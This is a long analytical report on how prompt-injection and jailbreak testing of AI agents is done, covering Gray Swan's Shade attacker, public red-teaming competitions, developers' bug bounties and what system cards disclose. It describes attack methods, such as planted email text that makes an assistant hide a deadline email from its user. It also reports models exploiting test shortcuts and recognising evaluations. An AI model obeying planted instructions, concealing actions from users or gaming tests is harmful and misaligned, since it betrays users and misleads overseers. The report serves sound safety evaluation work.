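The two coding rows are the most important in the table. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 without injection defences rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. In July, before Anthropic included the effects of its misuse classifiers, the earlier Shade had succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5. That attacker was too weak to show how vulnerable the system was, so a customer who read the July figure might have wrongly concluded that prompt injection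 was nearly solved for coding agents.

Tests with a weak attacker can also rank models wrongly. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade, but Fable 5.1 had the lower attack success rate against the stronger version.

The Opus 5 results also show why success per attempt and success per scenario need separate columns. Probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21%, making a single attack about one-fifth as likely to succeed. But Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, so the probes only delayed an attacker who could try that many times.

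Successes can also be concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, Opus 5's rate of 0.18% came from five successes, all in one scenario, while Fable 5.1's two successes came from two scenarios. Opus 5 therefore had more successful attacks but fewer vulnerable scenarios, though Anthropic rightly says the difference in rates is too small to distinguish from noise.

### When an older model answers

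Fable 5.1's coding results are harder to interpret because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answered instead. Anthropic passes requests to Opus 4.8 when the cyber classifier blocks them. In the test with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, and no attack on those succeeded.

With the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model, Opus 4.8, and roughly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack.

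A safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product easier to hijack, because it replaced a robust model with a weaker one. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Users get the combined system, and until Anthropic fixes this, 56.87% is a fair figure for that system without probes. The figure is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

The 2,826 failures also don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. It answered only the requests that the classifier didn't divert, and the diverted attacks may have been the more dangerous ones. A clean test would run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the cyber classifier switched off. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on, so Gray Swan can't run that test.

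Several other independent organisations had a similar problem with Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, they couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were measuring. If a system can switch models during a test, the tester needs a record of which one produced each answer.

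### How realistic is an attacker with 200 attempts?

Anthropic argues that the Shade tests are deliberately harsh. The attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic therefore treats the stronger Shade as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens to customers, though it will use this version as its main coding benchmark from now on.

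This argument is convincing for a bank's private agent, whose instructions and tools an outsider can't see. It is weaker for a product anyone can buy. An attacker can install the same coding agent, keep the default settings, practise on his own account and approach a victim only once an attack works. The victim would then see one attempt instead of two hundred. The developer might notice the practice attempts, but they wouldn't show up in the victim's own monitoring.

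The real risk to a customer probably lies between the earlier Shade's results and the stronger version's, and it will differ between customers. Testers could narrow the range by training Shade on half of the scenarios and testing it on the other half, which would show how well an attacker does in a setting it hasn't practised on.

### The developers' own attacks

Developers also attack their own agents, and they can start long before outsiders get access. The automated attacker that OpenAI uses against its browser agent found strategies that its human testers had missed. For Anthropic, professional red teamers first developed browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran those attacks on later models, in 110 environments that it had kept out of training.

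With auto mode on, none of the attacks worked on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. No attack had worked on Opus 5 in the July version of the test either, which had 129 environments, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, given that Opus 4.8 without these defences fell to 31.5% of the attempts in July. But "solved" is too strong, because even if the 129 environments were a random sample of all browser tasks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The environments were not a random sample, and the attackers had only ten attempts at each.

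The September test also used attacks that had been aimed at an older model. A zero on that test shows that auto mode stops those attacks, but not how it would hold up against someone who spent a month studying it. Anthropic was more cautious about an earlier browser result, a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that this rate still represents meaningful risk.

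OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail, while Anthropic reports the share that succeed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection by the user and 97.13% against instructions planted in outside material. This means direct injections succeeded 0.01% of the time and planted instructions succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 300 times as often.

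We can't tell from these scores whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is much worse than Opus 5's 0.4% on IPI if it comes from single attempts, but better than Opus 5's 4.8% if the attackers had 15 attempts. The two companies also used different attacks, so we couldn't tell which model is safer even if the number of attempts matched.

### Errors in grading and setup

A person or an automated grader must decide which attacks succeeded before anyone can calculate a success rate. According to *Gray Swan*, a notes page on the Mythos Preview card, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected problems with ART's grading, and the published figures use the corrected grading.

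Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works in 0.1% of attempts, and the grader mistakenly counts 0.5% of the failures as successes. The reported rate will be about 0.6%, and five out of six reported successes will be mistakes. Testers can catch these errors by checking the few reported successes by hand. Missed successes are harder to catch because they are hidden among thousands of real failures. To find them, testers would also need to check a random sample of the attempts graded as failures.

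A program can often check directly whether a prompt injection succeeded, as in Anthropic's browser test. Jailbreaks are harder to grade because an alarming answer can be wrong, and even a vague answer can contain the one detail an expert needed.

Errors can also occur before grading, when a test is run with the wrong settings. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic's interface had started to turn it on by default. For Opus 5 in computer use, the reported rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% after the correction in September. The new treatment of blocked requests may account for part of the rise, but for over a month the figure published for Opus 5 without thinking was for a different setting. Anthropic published the error, which is unusual.

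### Models that have seen the test

A developer can make its model look safer by training it on the attacks in the test, just as a student can score higher by seeing the exam paper beforehand. This can be deliberate or accidental. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that developers sometimes admit to accidental cases in "contamination disclosures".

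Developers are supposed to train on known prompt-injection attacks, which makes it hard to separate legitimate training from training on the test. Each attack that participants in Gray Swan's competitions discover is useful both for defence and as a test question, but a developer that trains on it spoils it as a test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results, relies on benchmarks whose contents the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model trained on similar attacks from an earlier competition could still do better on the private ones than on a truly new kind of attack.

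Shade's attacker trains on the same scenarios that Gray Swan later uses for the test, which makes its success rate higher than it would be in unfamiliar settings. The attacker also practices against older models, which lowers the rate. Nobody has published a measurement of which effect is larger.

Fixed tests also become less informative over time. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competitions, Zou argues that tests with predefined behaviours and attacks that don't adapt create a false sense of security. Gray Swan sells an alternative to such tests, but Anthropic makes the same point in both of its system cards, even though this makes its own good scores on them less impressive. The results from the stronger version of Shade on Opus 5 are good evidence that Zou and Anthropic are right.

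### Comparing developers

Developers give their attackers different numbers of attempts, so their headline rates are rarely comparable. Anthropic alone uses 10 attempts in its browser test, 15 in the IPI results and 200 for Shade. Success rates also depend on the type of attack, so publishing only a baseline rate can be badly misleading even if the rate is accurate. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, the testing company OpenAI moved to buy in 2026, attacked GPT-5.2, its jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

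The simplest remedy is for one tester to attack every model the same number of times. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, does this for 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap as large as Nemotron's is unlikely to come from grading errors or the choice of scenarios, but a new set of attacks could easily change the order of the leading models. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% in September would have put it ahead of both Gemini models, which suggests that the attacks have already changed.

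Even within the tracker, benchmarks measure success differently. Those for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt jailbreaks the model. On the chemical benchmark, Gray Swan reports 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures aren't comparable to the prompt-injection figures, which allow 15 attempts. iAfrica reports that both kinds of safeguard weaken under sustained pressure, so a persistent attacker would do better than the single-attempt figures suggest.

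Gray Swan says that it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it also sells testing to some of the developers it ranks, so this claim deserves some scrutiny. Nvidia developed 12 new benchmarks with Gray Swan and still has the worst prompt-injection result in the tracker, which is weak evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favor its partners. A developer that distrusts its score could run its own tests with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards, then publish the results, including the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

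## Public competitions and bug bounties

Many of the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmarks come from people who compete for prize money and have no contract with a developer. A public competition lets hundreds or thousands of people attack a group of models for a few weeks. A bug bounty usually stays open longer and pays for individual reports. Developers use both to reach people they would not have thought to hire. Competitions mostly reward large numbers of successful attacks, while Anthropic's bounties offer tens of thousands of dollars for one rare attack.

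### How a competition works

The organisers first write scenarios, each with an AI agent, rules for the agent to follow and a harmful goal for the participants. In one scenario from Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, the agent is a medical clerk that may look up only the current patient's records, and participants have to obtain someone else's. The agent's tools are simulated, so no real patient is at risk.

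Participants don't know which model they are attacking. In a later competition, Gray Swan gave the models different false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names. Otherwise many people might have attacked the most famous model or the first on the list, and the results would partly have reflected how much attention each model got.

Judges then decide whether an attack succeeded. A program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action, and a language model can grade what the agent told the user. In the 2025 challenge, automated judges ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts from the government institutes. Quick rulings help participants improve their attacks, but a lenient automated judge may reward attacks that didn't work.

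The prize rules also affect what participants submit. The 2025 challenge paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Paying for the total encourages participants to reuse a trick that works, but the prize for being first draws them to models that nobody has broken yet.

### The 2025 challenge and its successor

UK AISI sponsored both of Gray Swan's best-documented competitions together with frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed the first, the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, became its second judge. Gray Swan (2025) announced this on April 2, four days before the challenge ended, and put the prize pool at $170,000. The second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is the one that CAISI described in 2026. Its full results are in a paper by Dziemian, Lin and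 colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| When | March 8 to April 6, 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Final prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

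In the first competition, participants broke every model in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, versus 5.7% for direct requests. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. An agent may therefore refuse a forbidden request from a user but carry out the same request when it appears in a document.

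The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12.7%, even though only about one attempt in thirty succeeded. The paper divides successes by user sessions, and the two figures probably differ because one session can contain several attempts. The organisers also warn that OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had spent weeks practising on other models, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

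The second competition made the attacks more realistic by adding a requirement, in most scenarios, that the agent hide the harmful action from the user as well as carry it out. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user misses the deadline.

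Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates leave out many harmful actions because they count only attempts that also met other conditions, such as concealment. An agent that sends a user's money to a stranger does nearly as much harm if it tells the user afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's instruction in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions. For Opus 4.5, the share was 23.7%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

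In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their planted text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, since more skilled attackers might have done better and the count excludes attacks that the user would have noticed. Participants also kept finding working attacks against each model at a roughly steady rate until the competition closed.

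Afterwards the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that breaks the most robust model probably works on almost every other model, so it is the most useful for defenders to study and the most dangerous to leak.

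### Who gets the successful attacks

After the second competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model, along with the software for running the scenarios.

The published attacks are about 1% of the successful ones. A small company that builds agents can use the software to test its own attacks, or ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on a model, but it can't study the unpublished attacks. The published attacks were chosen to avoid endangering users of closed models. They may still endanger people who use Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, is not among the partners the paper names.

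For the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan planned a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and keep developers from fitting their models to known attacks. Other organisers have been more open. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft and several other organisations, describes a public prompt-injection challenge and links to its dataset on Hugging Face.

It is less clear what Gray Swan itself may do with the attacks. Gray Swan wrote on *Agent Red Teaming*, the page inviting people to the 2025 challenge, that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". But it now advertises its commercial filter, Cygnal, as trained on attacks from its contests. Both statements can be true if later contests had different terms. Participants would still benefit if the company stated plainly which attacks go into the product, since they are doing part of its research for a chance at a prize.

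Gray Swan now runs the second competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer Reflection in November, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New rounds keep the benchmark current and give developers a steady supply of attacks on their latest models.

### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI has run a bounty programme for ordinary software flaws since April 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the company had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, and DIGIT gives the maximum reward as $100,000. Jailbreaks never fitted this programme because, as OpenAI explained in an earlier version of its rules, model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

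In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for safety problems. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. It still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommended fixes.

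A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but the threshold is high. CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case. An injection that works on one email in twenty would not qualify, but an attacker who sent it to a thousand people could hijack about fifty agents if their chances were independent. A better rule might set a lower threshold for attacks that cause severe harm or that an attacker can easily repeat.

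Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers reward the jailbreaks that OpenAI's public programme excludes. The top payment has risen with each version, from $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak on safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) and now $35,000 in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The increases could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that Anthropic worries more about them as its models improve.

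Researchers must apply to join the current programme. Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its live classifiers. It pays them on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and judges the results at its sole discretion.

Anthropic opened another bounty in July 2026, for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5, after a reported jailbreak had led to the model's suspension. It invites security researchers to submit findings through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, treats the programme as a big change in the standing of jailbreak research, which security bounties had usually left out.

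| Bounty | What it rewards | Highest payment | Who can take part | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks, evasion of bans; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Researchers who apply through Bugcrowd | Follows the security bounty's rules, which have required OpenAI's authorisation |
| Anthropic classifier bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | That the programme exists and that they take part |
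| Anthropic Fable 5 bounty | Cyber jailbreaks | None given in the announcement | Security researchers | No rule in the announcement |

The non-disclosure agreement for the classifier bounty is stricter than Anthropic's rules for reporting software flaws. Participants need permission to publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, but Anthropic may use or publish their submissions indefinitely. For software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

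That last promise would matter even more for jailbreaks, which often transfer between companies' models. Anthropic has good reason to keep its list of biological questions secret, and perhaps the jailbreak too. But it could still let participants warn other developers privately, which would spread the information only to a few more people who can fix the problem.

### Researchers without a contract

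Someone who finds a jailbreak outside any bounty may have broken the developer's terms of use and could in theory face a claim under American computer-fraud or copyright law. A safe harbour is a promise not to pursue such claims against good-faith researchers.

OpenAI promised in its 2023 coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy to treat research under the policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to bring no copyright claim over the circumvention of technical controls, and to waive any of its terms that would interfere with that research. Researchers had to report promptly, test only the listed systems, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of each report.

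The 90 days were a target for OpenAI, and the policy did not let researchers publish once they had passed. In ordinary computer security, people who find flaws often set a deadline and publish when it passes, which gives the company a reason to hurry. A researcher who did this to OpenAI risked losing the safe harbour, because the policy withdrew it from anyone who disclosed a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". The clause was aimed at extortion, but it could also be read to cover a deadline set in good faith.

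The policy's list of systems covered OpenAI's websites, servers and cloud storage, so it did little for people who study how models behave. The earlier bounty rules also had the 90-day aim and extended the safe harbour to research on "model issues", including jailbreaks, though OpenAI paid nothing for them. OpenAI has since cut the disclosure policy to a few paragraphs that refer researchers to the bounty page for detailed rules.

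Disclosure rules written for software fit jailbreaks badly. OpenAI (2025) asks people who report software vulnerabilities to stay silent while it works on a fix, and then agrees on a disclosure timeline with them. The policy excludes jailbreaks. If it included them, a finder might wait forever to publish, since a developer can rarely say that a jailbreak is fixed for good.

The case for a wider safe harbour, set by law, starts from the limits of these promises. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on five developers' models needs a promise from each. A company can also change its promise, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic's rules for software flaws let the company decide "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, even if the research embarrasses it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises also don't mention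 account bans, which can end a project much sooner than a lawsuit.

Developers' published rules suggest how they would object to legal protection for researchers. The first problem is telling researchers from attackers. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and similar work on Fable 5, even though security professionals do this work every day, until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users. If the law protected anyone who claimed to be doing research, banned attackers would make that claim. Developers could also object that a jailbreak published early may harm people before anyone can fix it, and that researchers who test biological safeguards end up with dangerous answers on their laptops.

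These objections are good reasons to attach conditions to a safe harbour. A law could require researchers to register beforehand, report what they find, delete harmful outputs and wait for a fixed period before publishing. It could also protect unregistered people who find a jailbreak by accident, if they report it promptly. The objections are much weaker reasons to let the developer decide alone, because the developer also has an interest in keeping its failures quiet.

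### Crowds and contracted experts

Competitions are a cheap way to collect many attacks. The second competition paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and the judging. Competitions also reveal weaknesses that different companies' models share, because participants attack many of them under the same conditions. A contracted team that tests one developer's model may never learn that other models have the same weakness.

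Much of a competition's value comes from a few participants. In the second competition, one participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely applicable family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes of wording. A developer could have hired that person directly if it had known who they were, so competitions are partly a way to identify skilled attackers.

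Contracted experts do better than contestants when an attack depends on how a whole product works. Contestants attacking a simulated agent could not have found the configuration errors that UK AISI found in OpenAI's moderation system, or the software flaws that CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent, because the simulation did not include the real product's software. Prizes for speed and quantity also give people little reason to spend a week on a flaw that seems useless to an attacker.

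Public competitions are also less suited to testing whether models reveal dangerous knowledge. Judges of a biological jailbreak have to know whether the answer is correct, and an open competition would give the most harmful questions to thousands of strangers. As a compromise, Anthropic recruits from the public for its classifier bounty but shares the questions only with people it has accepted.

Newer competitions may find more of the vulnerabilities that only contracted experts find now. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in products people use. Participants can look for mistakes in the harness as well as in the model. They also come closer to real customers' systems, so the organisers will need to fix what they find faster than when every target was a simulation.

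## What developers and testers publish about the results

Most people learn about outside tests from a system card, where the developer decides how to describe them. Some testers also publish their own reports, and a few results appear in announcements or research papers.

### Four channels

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the company's answers to a questionnaire on the OECD's AI website. In it, OpenAI says it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide which findings to include.

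The card for GPT-6 Astra has between one and five paragraphs on each outside test of its safeguards or hacking ability. OpenAI says its account of the safeguards is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which includes details that could help attackers. The company's leadership used the internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient for launch, so readers of the card can't check that judgement against the same evidence.

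Developers also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in September 2026 and explained each change in a change log, including a correction to health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, gives only the date of each card's latest version, which for Gemini 4 Argon is October 13. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card should note the version's date.

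A tester's own report has more room for methods and limitations than a developer's summary, and the tester chooses what to emphasise. OpenAI says several assessors have published such reports alongside its own summaries. Its contracts require OpenAI to approve the reports before publication, which makes them less independent than they look.

Even when a developer and a tester announce their work jointly, the developer may publish most of the detail. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied nearly all the public detail about their work with UK AISI and CAISI.

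Research papers usually contain the best explanations of the methods, but they come out late. The full results of Gray Swan's competition in late 2025 appeared in 2026, when newer models were replacing the ones tested. Papers also tend to be about a technique or a benchmark, so customers can seldom learn from them whether a developer fixed a particular weakness.

### OpenAI's list of what to report

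In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI recommends that standards for third-party evaluations require six kinds of detail:

- **The claim.** Does the test compare systems, estimate the most a model can do, or measure safeguards?
- **The content.** What tasks did the testers set, and what skills or failures do those tasks examine?
- **The system.** Which model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards did they test?
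- **The budget.** How many attempts did they make, how long did they take, and what did it cost?
- **The elicitation.** How did they draw out the result, and how closely did the test match the broader claim?
- **The validity checks.** What did they do to rule out a misleading score?

Suppose a firm reports that it found no universal jailbreak in a model's biological safeguards. Under this list, the firm would also state that three specialists and an automated attacker spent 80 hours testing the launch version with every classifier on, and that a biologist checked a sample of the answers graded as harmless. A reader could then compare the result with one from a team that spent 400 hours.

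The last item on the list can change a result a great deal. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Models can also recognise a test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising the evaluation. In a jailbreak test, a model that recognises the testers might refuse more often than it would with a criminal.

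The list is good on how testers obtained a result but does not cover what happened afterwards. A report could satisfy all six items without mentioning whether the developer fixed the weakness or anyone retested the fix. OpenAI also says details can be withheld because of security and confidentiality concerns. That exception is reasonable, but a developer could use it to leave out almost anything.

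### The attacker a test assumes

A safeguard that stops a casual user may not stop a ransomware gang that can spend a month on the attack. If testers report only that a safeguard held, without saying how strong an attacker they imitated, readers can't tell which attackers it would stop.

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its team found a universal jailbreak, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that kept the jailbreak working through long tasks. According to OpenAI, testers who work without such tools may underestimate how severe an attack can become and how likely it is to succeed.

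The playbook also asks evaluators to consider reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate, because cost affects which attackers are deterred. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. At $20 an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $2,000, which might deter someone hoping to steal a few hundred dollars but not a gang expecting a $1 million ransom.

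OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated jailbreak testing for Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours just to run the target model. Many of the company's internal red teamers could also see the model's chain of thought and OpenAI's private safeguard policies, so these tests simulate a far stronger attacker than a lone criminal.

### Recent cards compared with the list

The table applies the main items to outside tests in recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column adds what the playbook omits.

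| Test | Tester named? | Access and effort stated | Success rate | Unresolved weakness disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompt injection | Gray Swan | Injection defences off, misuse classifiers on; up to 15 attempts | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Yes: in a separate coding test, a classifier diverted requests to an older model that was easier to hijack |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | Gray Swan | A version with safeguards on; up to 15 attempts | 8.5% within 15 attempts | Only through the success rate |
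| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | No: "four private red-teaming organizations" | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request; no hours or attempts | None; no jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria | None from these firms |
| GPT-5.6, cyber jailbreaks | UK AISI | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often found within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Yes: the institute expected to find more |
| GPT-5.5, cyber jailbreaks | UK AISI | Six hours of expert work | Worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied | Yes: the institute could not verify the final fix |

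The prompt-injection entries come closer to meeting the list than the entry for Astra's private jailbreak testers. Hijacked agents are easier to count than jailbreaks, but a developer could still state how many hours its jailbreak testers worked. OpenAI published how much computing power it used for its own attacks on Astra, but its account of the four private firms includes no comparable figure.

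That makes the firms' result hard to interpret. OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that passed a two-stage screening. The screening was like the one for GPT-5.6 and used ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, as its cyber test. A firm might have found a jailbreak that worked on a handful of requests but was left out of the result. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and the company says it has mitigated them. The firms may have found nothing comparable because they had less access or less time, but readers would need to know how many hours the firms spent to judge this.

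OpenAI disclosed more about UK AISI's results on the two earlier models, though those results were worse for the company. It may have done so because the institute publishes its own findings, so leaving the results out of the card would not have kept them private.

Two system cards can report different results for the same model even when both name the tester and state the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 20.0% for the same model and number of attempts on a version of the same benchmark. The two companies probably used different attacks or settings.

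SecureBio reported both kinds of error when it tested Astra's biological safeguards. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The answers to the 17.1% of harmful requests that were not refused may not all be equally risky, since SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the risk of such answers varies a lot.

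The system testers examined may also differ from the one a customer buys. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that runs the same model with more computing power. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, but Pro customers should check which results come from tests of GPT-5.5 alone.

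Cards have improved in at least one respect. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had nothing equivalent to Promptfoo's finding that jailbreaks worked far more often over several turns of conversation. The Astra card includes a multi-turn jailbreak test that uses OpenAI's own automated attackers, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt.

### Google and Meta

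Google's reporting on outside tests has been thinner. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted the pages developers devoted to safety. According to its July edition, Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had half a page on external evaluations. Page counts are a crude measure, since half a page could hold every item on OpenAI's list, but it would leave little room to explain any of them.

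When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Mowshowitz objected that its safety documents did not name the external testers. Readers couldn't judge whether the testers were competent or ask them to confirm Google's account. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, Google also mentions red teaming of the Gemini app by "external raters" but doesn't identify them.

The information can also be hard to find. Samadi notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Google split its safety case for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods. Someone who reads only the card may conclude that Google left out a test it described elsewhere.

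In April 2025, Fortune reported that safety experts had criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Samadi finds that Meta's documents for Muse Spark, released a year later, are much clearer about risk thresholds, external evaluations and how the company decides whether to release a model.

### Two accounts of one test

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and both OpenAI and Irregular's report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describe the tests. These are capability tests, but comparing the two accounts shows what a tester's own report can add to a developer's summary.

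The headline figures match. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which appears to be Irregular's hardest set of real targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI's summary includes results that make Astra look less dangerous, such as its failure to break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven top-tier challenges. The summary also includes alarming results, such as a flaw that let an outsider read and change data in a widely used cloud database.

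Irregular designed FrontierCyber to measure how models' abilities change over time, using real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra's 38% is therefore best read as a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 15%. It is not the chance that Astra would break into a system picked at random, because Irregular chose the mix of easy and hard targets.

The two accounts also emphasize different improvements. Irregular says that Astra improved most on FrontierCyber, where it solved about two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor. OpenAI reports that the average success rate rose by 32 percentage points to 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attacks, and by 23 points on FrontierCyber. Both can be right, because the FrontierCyber improvement is larger as a ratio and the CyScenarioBench improvement is larger in percentage points. Someone who reads only one account might not notice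 that the ranking depends on which measure is used.

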